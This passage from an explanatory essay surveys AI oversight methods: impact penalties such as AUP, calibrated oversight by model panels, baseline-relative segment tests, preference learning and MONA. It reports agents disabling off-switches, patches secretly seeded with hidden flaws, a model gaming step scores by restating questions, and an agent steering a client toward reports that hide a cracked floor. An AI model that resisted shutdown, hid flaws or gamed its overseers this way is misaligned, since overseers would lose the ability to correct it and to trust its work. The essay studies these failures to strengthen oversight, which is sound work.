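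With $\gamma_r = 1$, the agent is penalized only for permanent losses. Lifting the vase off the belt then carries no penalty, because the agent could put it back, so the inaction baseline no longer causes offsetting. The drawback is that the agent also receives no penalty for changes that people could reverse only with a lot of work.

*Attainable Utility Preservation* (AUP), from Turner and colleagues, replaces states with goals. The agent's reward becomes

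$$R_{\mathrm{AUP}}(s,a) = R(s,a) - \lambda\,\frac{\sum_i \big|Q_{R_i}(s,a) - Q_{R_i}(s,\varnothing)\big|}{\sum_i Q_{R_i}(s,\varnothing)}.$$

$R$ is the ordinary reward for the task, and $\varnothing$ means doing nothing for one step. Each $R_i$ is an *auxiliary reward*, a goal the designers don't actually want the agent to pursue. $Q_{R_i}(s,a)$ is the total later reward the agent could collect under $R_i$ if it took action $a$ now and then pursued that goal as well as possible. The numerator adds up how much the action changes these totals across all the auxiliary rewards. Dividing by the totals after doing nothing turns the change into a proportion, and $\lambda$ sets how large the penalty is for that proportion.

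Suppose there are two auxiliary goals. Their values are 10 and 6 if the agent does nothing, and 8 and 7 if it takes the action. The changes of 2 and 1 add up to 3, about 19% of the do-nothing total of 16. With $\lambda$ = 0.67, which Turner and colleagues used by default, the penalty for the action is about 0.13.

The auxiliary goals can be random. An action that destroys the agent's ability to achieve many random goals probably also destroys its ability to achieve the goal people actually have. Turner and colleagues found that five random goals were enough in the grid with the box.

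Because the penalty uses an absolute value, the agent is also penalized for becoming *more* capable. An agent that disables its off-switch improves its prospects on almost every goal compared with being shut down, so a penalty on losses alone would not penalize this. In Turner and colleagues' tests, an agent penalized only for losses did disable the switch. The disadvantage, as Krakovna and colleagues noted in 2018, is that the absolute value also penalizes desirable improvements.

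The off-switch also shows why rollouts matter. Suppose a single auxiliary goal gives 1 point for every step the agent stays on, with later points discounted by 0.4% a step. Disabling the switch now is worth 250 points. Doing nothing now and disabling it at the next step, just in time to avoid shutdown, is worth 249, so the difference in a one-step comparison is 1. If the rollout continues until the agent would have shut down, the difference is 250.

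AUP with rollouts passed all five of Turner and colleagues' grid tests. Versions that used a starting-state baseline, an inaction baseline or a penalty only on losses each failed at least one.

These grids are good evidence about what a penalty gives an agent reason to do, but weak evidence about large environments, because the planning agents had perfect models of the grids. In *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020) tested AUP in SafeLife, a game where patterns of cells grow and die, with billions of possible states. They compared how much an AUP agent and an agent trained on the task reward alone disturbed green cells that the reward ignored. With a single auxiliary reward, the AUP agent caused between 28% and about 75% as much disturbance as the ordinary agent, depending on the task. It also earned 11% more reward in the one task with random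 events, though it earned less in another.

The default maximum $\lambda$ of 0.1 worked well, 0.5 made the agent more cautious, and higher values made it stop moving.

### When doing nothing is dangerous

Lindner and colleagues point out that a car on a highway will probably crash if the system driving it does nothing. When the default is dangerous, the penalty can also miss other harm. In an example from Krakovna and colleagues' 2018 paper, an agent driving along a winding road spills coffee in the car. Under stepwise inaction, the spill adds no penalty, because doing nothing would have crashed the car and spilled the coffee too. Similarly, if doing nothing would let a storm soak the materials under the half-finished roof, an agent that carelessly leaves them in a puddle may not be penalized.

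Researchers disagree about what the default is for. Krakovna and colleagues argued in 2020 that it should represent what would happen anyway, not a safe course of action. Doing nothing may have bad results, but the agent did not cause them. Lindner and colleagues want a default that is safe in itself. I think the first view makes sense if the aim is only to decide what to blame on the agent, but the spilled coffee example shows that the agent can then escape blame for a real disaster because the default would have led to one too. A default such as "keep following the road" would help, though someone has to design it for each task.

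Lindner and colleagues raise another difficulty for chaotic environments, where any action changes a great deal. If moving a crane alters the later weather, the world ends up very different from how it would have been had the agent done nothing. A large penalty stops the agent from working at all, while a small one may allow real harm along with the harmless changes. Better predictions make this worse, because an agent that foresees more consequences is penalized for more differences. Designers can use a coarser description of the world, but it will still include large effects such as changes in the weather.

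### Adjusting the penalty after each loss

Turner and colleagues fix $\lambda$ in advance or raise it on a schedule during training, and have no rule for choosing a value that gives a particular level of safety. Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, propose adjusting $\lambda$ while the agent works. Their method, *Calibrated Collective Oversight*, also replaces the values of auxiliary goals with scores from a group of overseers. An overseer can be a small language model, a simple rule or anything else that can score an action.

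At each step the agent has a finite list of possible actions that includes the default $a_0$. The agent gives each action a utility $U(s,a)$, which says how much it favours that action. Each overseer $i$ gives each action a score $q_i(s,a)$, and the penalty is the summed difference from the default:

$$\Delta(s,a) = \sum_{i=1}^{N}\big|q_i(s,a) - q_i(s,a_0)\big|.$$

The method then chooses the action with the highest $U(s,a) - \lambda_t\,\Delta(s,a)$, and takes the default if there is a tie.

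Suppose the warehouse agent is deciding how to pay its subcontractors, and three overseers score each plan between 0 and 1:

| Plan | Utility | Overseers' scores | Penalty Δ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual schedule (default) | 0.2 | 0.9, 0.9, 0.8 | 0 |
| Small change | 0.5 | 0.8, 0.8, 0.7 | 0.3 |
| Bizarre schedule | 1.0 | 0.4, 0.5, 0.2 | 1.5 |

When $\lambda$ is below about 0.42, the agent chooses the bizarre schedule despite the overseers' low scores. Between that value and 1 it chooses the small change, and at 1 or above it keeps the usual schedule.

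After the action, somebody observes a loss $\ell_t$ between 0 and 1, where 0 means that nothing went wrong. The next value of $\lambda$ is

$$\lambda_{t+1} = \lambda_t + \eta(\ell_t - \alpha),$$

where $\alpha$ is the average loss the firm is willing to accept and $\eta$ sets the size of the adjustment. With $\eta$ = 0.3 and $\alpha$ = 0.05, a loss of 1 adds 0.3 × 0.95 = 0.285, and each safe step removes 0.3 × 0.05 = 0.015. It therefore takes 19 safe steps to cancel one loss, which makes one loss in twenty steps, or 5%.

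Suppose the firm starts with $\lambda$ = 0, the bizarre schedule always causes a loss of 1, and the other plans are safe. After two losses, $\lambda$ is 0.57 and the agent switches to the small change. Eleven safe steps bring $\lambda$ down to 0.405, so the agent tries the bizarre schedule again. Another loss raises $\lambda$ to 0.69, and after 19 safe steps it is back at 0.405. From then on, the agent causes a loss once every twenty steps. The method never learns that this schedule is the problem, because it carries only $\lambda$ from one step to the next. In this example, harm actually happens at the 5% rate, even though a better plan with no losses is available throughout.

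The bound on the average loss follows from adding up the updates. After $n$ steps,

$$\text{average loss} = \alpha + \frac{\lambda_n-\lambda_0}{\eta n}.$$

The average can stay far above $\alpha$ only if $\lambda$ keeps growing, and it cannot. Let $\bar\lambda$ be a value at which the default wins in every state. Once $\lambda$ reaches it, the agent takes the default, which Overman and Bayati assume is harmless, so $\lambda$ falls again. A single update can carry it past $\bar\lambda$ by at most $\eta$. This gives

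$$\text{average loss} \le \alpha + \frac{(\bar\lambda-\lambda_0)/\eta + 1}{n},$$

provided that $\lambda_0$ starts no higher than $\bar\lambda + \eta$. For the payment example, $\bar\lambda$ is 1, so the limit is about 9.3% after 100 steps and 5.4% after 1,000. The proof makes no assumption about how the situations arise, and it holds even if an adversary picks them.

The proof requires every alternative to differ from the default in at least one overseer's score. If a harmful action gets exactly the same scores as the default, its penalty is zero and no value of $\lambda$ will prevent it. The proof does not require good overseers. Even random scores would be enough, as long as each alternative's scores differed from the default's. The agent would then avoid good and bad actions alike, but the average loss would still approach the target or stay below it.

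### Whether the overseers add anything

Overman and Bayati tested the method on SWE-bench Lite, a set of 300 real problems from software projects, each with tests that check whether a proposed code change, or *patch*, solves it. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote three patches for each problem. The thorough one took 9 to 12 turns of tool use, the middle one 5 to 8, and the minimal one, which served as the default, 1 to 4. The utility was the number of turns divided by 12, so the choice rule favoured the thorough patch unless the overseers objected. With probability one half, the researchers secretly told the agent to hide a flaw in the thorough patch, but they never did this for the other two.

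The overseers were ten separate runs of a smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5. Each saw the problem, the patch and four random files from the project, and scored from 1 to 10 how clean and safe the patch looked. In the results, "misaligned" means that the chosen patch carried a hidden flaw:

| Method | Misaligned | Solved |
|---|---|---|
| Always the default | 0.0% | 12.0% |
| Target of 1% | 1.3% | 13.0% |
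| Target of 5% | 5.0% | 14.3% |
| Target of 10% | 9.7% | 15.3% |
| Target of 15% | 14.0% | 16.7% |
| Target of 20% | 17.0% | 17.7% |
| Target of 25% | 21.0% | 19.7% |
| No penalty | 55.0% | 29.0% |

The misaligned share is close to the target in every row, but the update rule pushes it there even with poor overseers. We want to know how much more work gets done at the same level of risk.

Overman and Bayati don't compare their method with a random mix of the two extremes, but their table provides the figures to do so. If a firm used the thorough patch for a random one in eleven problems and the minimal patch for the rest, 55%/11 = 5% of its patches would be misaligned and it would solve 12.0% + 17.0%/11, or about 13.5%, of the problems. The overseers' 14.3% is 43 of the 300 problems, compared with about 41 for the mix. With 300 problems, a solve rate near 14% has a standard error of about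 2 percentage points, so the gap is too small for the experiment to resolve. The method beats the mix at all six targets, by between 0.3 and 1.2 points, but the researchers replayed all six from the same patches and scores, so the results are not independent.

The table also has no row for always choosing the middle patch. That policy would have had no misaligned patches by design, and may well have solved more problems than the minimal patch did, although a real firm wouldn't know that the middle patches were clean.

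An earlier version of the experiment gives some idea of how often the overseers raised false alarms. In that version, 30% of the most comprehensive patches were misaligned. With a target of 5%, the method blocked 79% of these and let misaligned patches through in 6.3% of all cases. But it fell back on the default in 66% of cases, more than twice the share with a misaligned patch.

The overseers look more useful in the second set of experiments, on MACHIAVELLI, a collection of text-based games in which players can often get ahead by lying, stealing or hurting others. Claude Sonnet 4.5 played two of the games, and five runs of Haiku 4.5 scored each option, one for harm, one for honesty, and so on. The default was the option with the fewest ethical violations. The averages over ten runs of 100 steps per setting were:

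| Method | *Hero of Kendrickstone*: violations | Reward | *Pendragon Rising*: violations | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always the default | 0.0% | 35.0 | 0.0% | 250.0 |
| Target of 5% | 6.2% | 39.5 | 6.1% | 316.2 |
| Target of 10% | 10.9% | 49.0 | 8.2% | 332.2 |
| Target of 15% | 12.7% | 55.5 | 12.0% | 343.3 |
| No penalty | 21.5% | 54.0 | 30.0% | 435.0 |

The same arithmetic works here if a coin flip decides whether the agent always takes the default or plays without a penalty for a whole game. The method earned more than this mix would in five of the six settings. The largest relative gain was in *Hero of Kendrickstone* at a target of 15%, where the method earned 55.5 and the mix would earn about 46. Ten runs per setting is not many, but this is a better sign that the overseers told good actions from bad ones than anything in the table of patches. However, separate runs of Sonnet 4.5,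 the same model that was playing, identified the violations.

Adjusting $\lambda$ has its most convincing advantage when conditions change. In one test, the chance that the thorough patch was misaligned jumped from 20% to 80% after 100 problems and fell back after another 100. With a target of 5%, adjusting $\lambda$ gave misaligned shares of 6.7%, 6.1% and 3.8% in the three periods. A majority vote of the overseers, with a threshold that Overman and Bayati refitted to all past results after each problem, gave 8.8%, 18.2% and 4.6%. In a grid where the number of animals in the agent's way varied with the season, the method also earned more than AUP with a fixed $\lambda$, 70 against 62, at almost the same rate of harm.

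### Harmful defaults and losses nobody sees

AUP uses the default only as a standard of comparison, but in Calibrated Collective Oversight the agent also takes the default when $\lambda$ is high, so the default's safety matters much more. The researchers made it safe by construction in their experiments. They never asked for a flaw in the minimal patch, and in the games they counted only violations beyond those of the least bad option. Taking the default would therefore count as a loss of zero even if every option involved killing someone.

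The update rule fails when the default action is too dangerous. Suppose that pausing work on the site causes a serious loss 10% of the time, because of storms and unfinished roofs, and the target is 5%. Every loss raises $\lambda$ and pushes the agent toward pausing. Once the agent always pauses, $\lambda$ rises by an average of 0.3 × (0.10 − 0.05) = 0.015 per step, so the agent tends to keep pausing, and serious losses occur at twice the target rate.

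Overman and Bayati tested four ways of choosing the default for the patches, three of which relied on the overseers' scores. With a target of 10%, the misaligned share stayed between 9.8% and 11.1%. The result suggests the default need not be perfect when the overseers can usually find a clean patch, but it doesn't help when every available option is risky.

The update rule also assumes that somebody notices the losses. If the client discovers only half of the cracked floors, the rule holds the *discovered* losses near 5% while the true rate can reach 10%. Overman and Bayati prove that random errors matter less over time if they average out to zero, but overlooking losses always makes the measured rate too low. For errors that need not average out, their bound on the loss rises by the largest possible error, which is 1 when a loss is missed entirely, and this makes the bound useless.

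If losses arrive at most $D$ steps late, the bound after $n$ steps rises by $D/n$. This increase is small for a patch that fails the next day. For the firm that starts 210 warehouses before the first floor cracks, $D$ is at least 210 if each warehouse counts as one step. The delay alone then adds at least 5 percentage points even after 4,200 warehouses, which would take the firm 70 years.

In the patch experiment, the researchers had arranged the flaws themselves, so they knew immediately whether a chosen patch was misaligned. A firm that could detect misaligned patches that reliably would do better to check each patch before using it. The method makes most sense for harm that is hard to predict but easy to recognize soon afterwards, like a customer complaint or a failed delivery.

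The penalty can also rule out good strategies. Because it uses absolute differences, an action that every overseer rates far better than the default is penalized as much as one they rate equally far worse. There was a reason for using absolute differences in AUP's off-switch case, but it doesn't obviously apply to scores for how clean a patch looks. An excellent strategy that looks strange, as Move 37 did, would probably get low scores and receive a large penalty too.

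Overman and Bayati say the method is less suited to extremely rare catastrophes, and they recommend also monitoring individual actions for those. The update rule explains why. If the target is one in a million and $\lambda$ starts at 0, nothing makes the agent more cautious until the first catastrophe has happened. The firm could instead start $\lambda$ at the highest value the proof allows, 1.3 in the payment example. But each safe step would then lower it by only 0.0000003, and the agent would take the default action about a million times before it tried anything else.

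## Judging short segments by what the baseline could do next

AUP and Calibrated Collective Oversight penalize the agent for any departure from the default, even a good one. The firm could avoid this with the *segment test*. After each short stretch of the agent's work, perhaps a day, the overseer asks whether that work has left the human manager better or worse placed to take over the site. To answer, the overseer has to know what a competent manager could do with a half-built warehouse.

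### Adding up the segments

The *value under the baseline*, written $V^b(s)$, is the total reward to expect from state $s$ if the baseline $b$ acts from there on. Suppose the only reward is the inspectors' score for the finished warehouse, and the human manager could expect a score of 10 at the start. The agent works through three segments. After the first, the manager could take over and expect a score of 12. After the second, this falls to 11. In the third segment the agent finishes the building, and the inspectors give it 15. The segments contributed +2, −1 and +4:

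$$10 + 2 - 1 + 4 = 15.$$

Each contribution is a segment's *advantage over the baseline*. If segment $k$ takes the site from state $s_k$ to state $s_{k+1}$ and earns a reward $R_k$ on the way, its advantage is

$$A_k = \mathbb{E}\big[R_k + V^b(s_{k+1})\big] - V^b(s_k).$$

When we add up the advantages of all $K$ segments, each value in the middle appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so these values cancel. The value after the last segment is zero because there is no more reward to earn. This leaves

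$$\mathbb{E}\big[A_0 + \dots + A_{K-1}\big] = \text{agent's expected total reward} - V^b(s_0).$$

So if no segment has a negative advantage, the agent does at least as well on average over the whole task as the baseline would. Unlike a test of finished warehouses, this condition also lets the firm dismiss the agent after any segment, put the manager in charge, and still expect a result at least as good as if the manager had run the project from the start.

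This result is the *performance difference lemma*. Kakade and Langford proved it for single actions with discounted rewards in *Approximately Optimal Approximate Reinforcement Learning* (2002). *When Does On-Policy Interaction Help?* (2026) also credits Howard's 1960 work. *Policy Improvement via Imitation of Multiple Oracles* (2020) extends the lemma to segments of unequal length, so the firm could check the foundations every hour and the painting once a week.

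The advantage is an average over all possible outcomes, and the actual outcome may differ from it. Suppose pouring concrete today has a 90% chance of raising the value from 10 to 12 and a 10% chance of lowering it to 5 because of frost. The expected value afterwards is 11.3, so the advantage is +1.3. An overseer who looked only at the result would reject this good decision one time in ten.

The lemma also averages over the states the agent reaches, which matters when the firm decides where to test. Suppose the firm lets the agent run single days on projects that managers otherwise run. Hundreds of good days there would be little evidence of how well it would do on day 200 of a project it has run alone, when the site may be unlike any that a manager would have produced. Kakade and Langford call this kind of difference between states a *measure mismatch*, and their algorithm limits the damage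 by giving the new policy only a small share of the decisions. For example, suppose rewards and values both run from 0 to 1, later rewards lose 1% per step, and the new policy has an average advantage of 0.1 in the states the old policy visits. The share that gives the largest guaranteed improvement is then one decision in 4,000. Testing the agent in the states it reaches removes the need for such a limit, but the overseer has to keep testing for as long as the agent works.

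### Small errors over many segments

The guarantee requires true values, but the overseer has only estimates, and small errors in them can add up. Suppose the agent works through 20 one-day segments, each with a true advantage of −0.5, and the overseer overrates each one by 0.5. Every segment then seems as good as the baseline and passes. The overseer misses a total loss of 20 × 0.5 = 10, so if the manager would have scored 10, the agent scores 0.

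Random errors would do less harm. If the overseer's errors were independent, with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 0.5, their total over 20 segments would have a standard deviation of about 2.2. But training pushes the errors in one direction, because an agent that learns to pass the test will favour whatever the overseer overrates.

Kakade and Langford quote a bound that shows how large the effect can be. Suppose no estimate of the old policy's value in any state is off by more than $\varepsilon$, and a new policy always takes the action that looks best according to those estimates. The bound allows the new policy to fall short of the old one by as much as

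$$\frac{2\gamma\varepsilon}{1-\gamma}.$$

With $\varepsilon$ = 0.25 and $\gamma$ = 0.95, this is 9.5. The factor of 2 is there because the overseer may overrate the result of the agent's action by 0.25 and underrate the result of the baseline's action by 0.25, so a real loss of 0.5 looks like a tie.

How much these errors add up depends on what the overseer compares. The overseer can compare the site this evening either with the site as the manager would have left it this evening or with the site this morning. With true values the two comparisons agree on average, but with mistaken values they can differ a lot. The first comparison can miss a loss of half a point every day of the project. For the second, the overseer gives each state one score and uses it both for the end of one segment and for the start of the next. If that score never falls and is never off by more than 0.25, the true value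 cannot have dropped by more than 0.5 over the whole project.

The figures in the written record also fall when a storm hits, and somebody then has to work out how much of the fall was the agent's fault. Comparing the agent's evening with the same evening under the manager removes the storm's effect, since the manager would have had the same weather.

A written record also fails if the errors grow as the site becomes less familiar. The scores might be right at the start and 10 points too high by the end, so the recorded score could stay at 10 while the true score falls to 0. The lemma in *Policy Improvement via Imitation of Multiple Oracles* holds for any scoring of the states, right or wrong, as long as the score after the end is zero. The overrating must therefore show up as one large loss when the inspectors give their verdict. By then it is too late to save the building, and the loss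 never shows up if nobody looks under the floor.

Rare disasters are the hardest errors to catch. Suppose the agent takes a 0.1% risk each day of losing all 10 points. This lowers the value under the baseline by 0.01, which no overseer would notice. After 400 working days, the chance of a disaster is 33%. Risk can build up in the same way over many short manoeuvres by a machine, even if its user could take back control after each one. Simulating the rest of the project would help only if the firm could do a huge number of runs. If final scores have a standard deviation of 2 points, it takes 40,000 runs from a single state to bring the standard error down to 0.01.

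### Sacrifices that only the agent can finish

The segment test also rejects some good plans. Suppose the warehouse agent cancels the normal deliveries and brings in the steel in an unusual order, so that two crews can work on the frame at once. After the first day, the value under the baseline falls from 10 to 8, because a manager who took over would not see an obvious way to use the steel filling the yard. After the second day, it is 6. On the third day the frame goes up, and the value rises to 16 because any manager could carry on from there.

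| Length of segment | Advantage of each segment | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| One day | −2, −2, +10 | Fails after the first day |
| Two days | −4, then the plan has stopped | Fails after the second day |
| Three days | +6 | Passes |

The lemma still holds here, since the daily advantages add up to 6. Requiring every segment to pass guarantees a good total, but it is stricter than necessary. The segment with an advantage of −1 in the first example would also have failed, and the agent might then never have reached the state from which it gained 4.

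Move 37 might have failed this test for the same reason. If a human taking over from AlphaGo could not have used the stone, a segment would have had to last about a hundred moves to include the move's benefit.

The firm could use longer segments, but these are harder to judge. If the agent has four options each day, there are 64 possible sequences over three days and about a trillion over 20. The overseer only has to judge the state at the end, but the longer the agent works alone, the less that state will resemble anything the manager has dealt with. The agent also has more time to do damage or to change what the overseer sees. Farquhar and colleagues warn that very long or consequential single steps are very hard to evaluate. At the extreme, one segment would last eighteen months, and the firm would again be comparing finished warehouses.

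The firm could instead keep the segments short and allow the value under the baseline to fall up to a fixed amount below its starting level. An allowance of 4 points would permit the steel plan. If the plan then failed and the manager took over, the firm would expect to lose at most 4 points, provided its estimates were right. A more ambitious plan would need a larger allowance, and the firm would have to decide how much to risk on a plan it doesn't understand.

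### What people compare when they watch a clip

People find it hard to give consistent scores such as 11 or 12, and often easier to say which of two things is better. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, showed people pairs of clips from simulated robots and Atari video games, each one or two seconds long, and asked which they preferred. They used the answers to train a *reward model*, a network that predicts a reward $\hat r$ for each moment, and trained the agent on the predicted rewards. The probability that a person prefers clip 1 to clip 2 is modelled as

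$$P(1 \succ 2) = \frac{e^{\sum \hat r_1}}{e^{\sum \hat r_1} + e^{\sum \hat r_2}},$$

where each sum runs over one clip. A clip with a total 1 point higher than the other's should win about 73% of the time under this formula.

The method worked well on simulated robotics tasks with little human effort. With 700 comparisons, agents did nearly as well across eight tasks as agents trained on the true reward. With 900, collected in under an hour, the researchers taught a simulated robot to do backflips. Results on Atari games were more mixed, even with 5,500 comparisons. In Qbert, the agent trained on human choices never learned to beat the first level, perhaps because short clips of the game are confusing.

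The experiments by Christiano and colleagues give some practical evidence about how long a segment should be. Longer clips were more useful per clip but less useful per frame. With very short clips, people spent much of their time working out what was happening. Once clips were long enough, judging time grew roughly in proportion to their length, and the researchers tried to use the shortest clips for which this was true. For a construction site, a comparable segment might last days or weeks.

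They also ran into the mismatch between the states people judge and the states the agent reaches. When all comparisons came from the beginning of training, the reward model captured only part of the true reward. In the tennis-like game Pong, this sometimes produced an agent that avoided losing points but never tried to score, so the volleys went on forever.

The formula assumes that people judge a clip by adding up how good each moment in it is. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) calls this sum the *partial return* and argues that it doesn't fully explain people's preferences. In one of its examples, the first clip shows a car speeding toward a brick wall and ends just before the crash. In the second, a car that was about to crash escapes with a scrape. The first clip has the higher partial return because nothing bad has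 happened yet, but most people would prefer the second.

Knox and colleagues propose that people judge clips by their *regret*, the amount by which the actions fall short of the best possible ones. If there is no randomness, the regret of a clip $\sigma$ is

$$\text{regret}(\sigma) = V^*(s_{\text{start}}) - \Big(\sum_{\sigma} r + V^*(s_{\text{end}})\Big),$$

where $V^*(s)$ is the total reward an ideal player would get from state $s$. In a grid where every step costs 1 point, two steps toward the goal and two steps away from it have the same partial return of −2. The first clip has a regret of 0. The second has a regret of 4, because the player has wasted two steps and needs two more to get back.

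To test which model describes people better, the researchers had people guide a delivery van through a grid of roads with coins, roadblocks and sheep, then compare pairs of clips. They removed anyone who scored poorly on a test of the rules or preferred hitting a sheep to avoiding one, which left 1,812 choices from 50 people. The regret model gave the choices people made a typical probability of about 57%, compared with 54% for partial return and 50% for a coin flip. The difference is small, and neither model predicts individual choices well. But with the difference in partial return held fixed, people still tended to prefer the clip that improved the van's prospects more. This is encouraging for the segment test because it suggests that people already pay some attention to where a clip leads.

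Regret is hard to rate because the rater has to know how well an *ideal* player would do. Knox and colleagues acknowledge that people are worse at recognizing optimal behaviour in areas where they have less expertise. A commentator who took Move 37 for a mistake would have given it a high regret. The segment test replaces the ideal player with the baseline, and so replaces $V^*$ with $V^b$. If the rater is the manager who would take over the site, they only have to judge their own prospects, which they may well know better than anyone.

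Even a rater's estimate of their own prospects depends on their beliefs. Marklund and Van Roy (2024), in *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, describe a person who wants a robot to reach treasure quickly and wrongly thinks that a robot leaving the grid on the left will reappear on the right. The person therefore prefers a clip in which the robot goes left. A system that learns from regret and knows how the grid works will conclude that something on the left is valuable.

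Marklund and Van Roy instead suggest that people judge a clip by its *bootstrapped return*, the reward within it plus the reward they expect afterward. The system then learns one function for the person's goals and another for their expectations, so it can attribute the choice to a false belief about the grid and still learn that the person wants the treasure. Marklund and Van Roy prove that learning the two separately recovers a reward function that matches the person's goals if, among other conditions, the person's choices between clips are consistent with what they want in the long run. This helps a system learn what people want, but it doesn't correct an overseer's false belief about what the manager could do with the site, so an overseer with that belief will still approve bad segments.

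| Method | What the rater has to judge |
|---|---|
| Partial return | How good each moment in the clip is |
| Regret | How well an ideal player would do from the start and from the end of the clip |
| Bootstrapped return | How good the clip is, plus what they expect to follow |
| Segment test | How well the baseline would do from the start and from the end of the clip |

The bootstrapped return is close to the segment test, but it doesn't subtract the value at the start. Suppose one clip raises the site's value from 5 to 8, and another lowers it from 12 to 11. The second has the higher bootstrapped return because it ends in the better state. The first scores higher on the segment test because it gained 3 points, while the second lost 1. Clips cut from different projects will often start from very different states, so the overseer has to be clear about which comparison the rater should make.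 *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) proposes training people and redesigning the screens they use so that their choices follow a chosen preference model. One such model compares clips by the change in expected reward. A firm might use the same approach to teach its inspectors to judge segments by what the manager could do next.

### Letting a reference model finish the task

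The segment test is much easier to run on a mathematics problem. A computer can go back to any point in a written solution, let a trusted model finish it many times, and count how often it gets the right answer. Math-Shepherd and similar methods score each step by the share of completions that succeed, so nobody has to read the steps.

Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Rewarding Progress*, argue that a step should get credit only for the change in that share. In one of their examples, one step starts from a promising position and lowers the chance of success by 0.05, while another starts from a poor position and raises it by 0.20. A search that keeps the partial solutions with the highest chance of success keeps the harmful step and drops the helpful one. Subtracting the chance before the step fixes this, just as subtracting the starting value does for two clips from different projects.

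A model in training can exploit a score that doesn't subtract the starting value. When Setlur and colleagues rewarded each step by a strong model's chance of solving the problem from that point, the model in training learned only to rephrase the question. The strong model can solve the problem with or without a restatement, so restating it scores high without risking an error. If the score were instead the change in the chance of success, a restatement would get about zero.

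They call the model that finishes the solutions the *prover*. It plays the role of the baseline, and the choice of prover matters a great deal. The researchers often used a prover that writes $K$ solutions and keeps the best one. If a single attempt succeeds with probability $q$, at least one of $K$ attempts succeeds with probability $1-(1-q)^K$. Suppose a step raises $q$ from 10% to 20%:

| Attempts by the prover | Chance before the step | Chance after | Credit for the step |
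|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 20% | 0.10 |
| 4 | 34% | 59% | 0.25 |
| 32 | 97% | 99.9% | 0.03 |

With 32 attempts, the prover almost always succeeds, even without a useful step, so the step earns little credit. The step also earns little credit with a very weak prover, which fails both before and after it. In the experiments, four attempts worked better than two or 32. Similarly, a brilliant manager on a building site could make the agent's careless work look harmless by fixing it, although the cost of the repairs would normally show up in the final score.

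Running these completions during training would be slow, so Setlur and colleagues ran them in advance and used the results to train a second model, a *process advantage verifier*, to predict the credit for each step. They tested it on a standard set of competition problems, using Google's Gemma 2 models with 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters. Searching for solutions with the verifier's guidance gave accuracy more than 8% higher than generating complete solutions and picking the one that looked best. Adding the verifier's predictions to the reward during training raised accuracy by more than 6% over training on final answers alone, and the models learned five to six times faster. Earlier automatic step scores had improved training by only 1 or 2%.

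The prover did not have to be as good as the model it helped train, which is the most relevant finding for oversight. For the 27-billion-parameter model, the 9-billion prover gave better search results than the 27-billion one. In training, the smallest model was the best prover for both the 2- and 9-billion models, even though they overtook it within a few updates. So a baseline can still be used to tell good steps from bad ones after the agent has surpassed it.

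However, the step scores were only added to the reward for a correct final answer, which a computer checked exactly. A model could take a step that made the prover's task harder and still earn a high total reward by solving the problem. That is sensible if the aim is faster learning, but it loses the protection of requiring every segment to pass. Setlur and colleagues didn't want to limit their models to improving somewhat on the prover, but a firm that cannot follow its agent's plans may want that limit.

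A building site also has no exact answer to check, so a segment may pass because it has made the *measurement* more favourable. Suppose the agent uses its first day to talk the client into accepting written reports. If the manager then took over and missed the crack in the floor, the client would rate the manager highly too. The value under the baseline, as measured by the ratings, has therefore gone up, and the segment passes. Farquhar and colleagues found that multi-step reward hacking can return when step scores depend on outcomes in this way, even if the agent learns only from the score for its current step.

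## Approval given before the outcome is seen

The warehouse agent learned to prefer written reports because its ratings arrived after it had acted, and anything that raised them counted as success. The overseer can instead score each action by how useful it looks for the future, before anyone sees the outcome. This score, the overseer's *approval*, may be mistaken, but the agent cannot raise it by influencing what later happens on the site.

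Farquhar and colleagues built MONA (*myopic optimization with non-myopic approval*) on this idea. Training optimizes only one step ahead, and the overseer accounts for longer-term effects when scoring each step.

### One step of reward and a prediction

MONA targets multi-step reward hacking but not *single-step reward hacking*, in which one undesired action earns a high reward by itself, as when a chatbot flatters its user.

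The two training objectives differ in a single term:

$$\text{ordinary:}\quad \pi(s_i)=\arg\max_a\big[\,r(s_i,a)+\mathbb{E}\,v(s_{i+1})\,\big]$$

$$\text{MONA:}\quad \pi(s_i)=\arg\max_a\big[\,r^I(s_i,a)+r^A(s_i,a)\,\big]$$

Here $r^I$ is the action's immediate reward, and $r^A$ is the approval, the overseer's estimate of how much the action improves the prospects for the rest of the task. The approval replaces $v(s_{i+1})$, the later rewards the agent would collect.

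In the warehouse's second month, the written reports beat the ground survey by 24 points to 22 under ordinary training. Suppose the firm now asks an engineer to approve each step. The engineer expects a survey to be worth 5 points on a site like this one and sees no benefit to the building from giving up site visits, so the reports score −1. The survey loses 2 points now, leaving a net score of 3, so the agent learns to commission it. The engineer didn't have to know that the floor would crack or suspect that the agent would hide it. But if the engineer had thought written reports would save everybody time and scored them at 4, the agent would have learned to switch to them.

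The agent can still become better at the task than the overseer. Farquhar and colleagues prove that if the approval equals the value of the next state under an expert policy, the trained agent's expected total reward from every state is at least as high as the expert's. This resembles the segment guarantee, with the expert as the baseline. The proof assumes exact predictions and perfect training.

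### Which later states the agent has a reason to control

Farquhar and colleagues use a *causal influence diagram* to work out which quantities each kind of training gives the agent a reason to influence. The diagram has an arrow from each quantity to whatever it directly affects. An agent has a *control incentive* on a quantity if a path of arrows runs from the agent's action, through that quantity, to a reward that training uses to judge the action.

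Under ordinary training, the agent's choice in month 2 affects the site that month, which affects the site in month 3, and so on to the last rating in month 18. All of those ratings count toward the choice's score, so the agent has a control incentive on every state and reward from month 2 on. Under MONA, only the immediate reward and the approval count. By the theorem, a MONA agent has a control incentive on the immediate state, the immediate reward and the approval for its current action, but on no later state or reward, so it gains nothing in month 2 by arranging what the client will see in month 9.

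The agent still has a reason to control the approval, so it may try to make a bad action look good. The theorem also covers only the incentives from this training. A model may already have a habit of hacking from elsewhere, or may take the first step of a hack only because that step happens to get approval. More foresight also doesn't always help the agent. Farquhar and colleagues constructed a small example in which an agent that looks one step ahead scores 91 points and one that looks two steps ahead scores −91.

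### Tests, loans and a blocked camera

Farquhar and colleagues compared MONA with ordinary training in three environments. In the two that used language models, both methods received the same rewards and differed only in whether the reward for the second step also affected training on the first.

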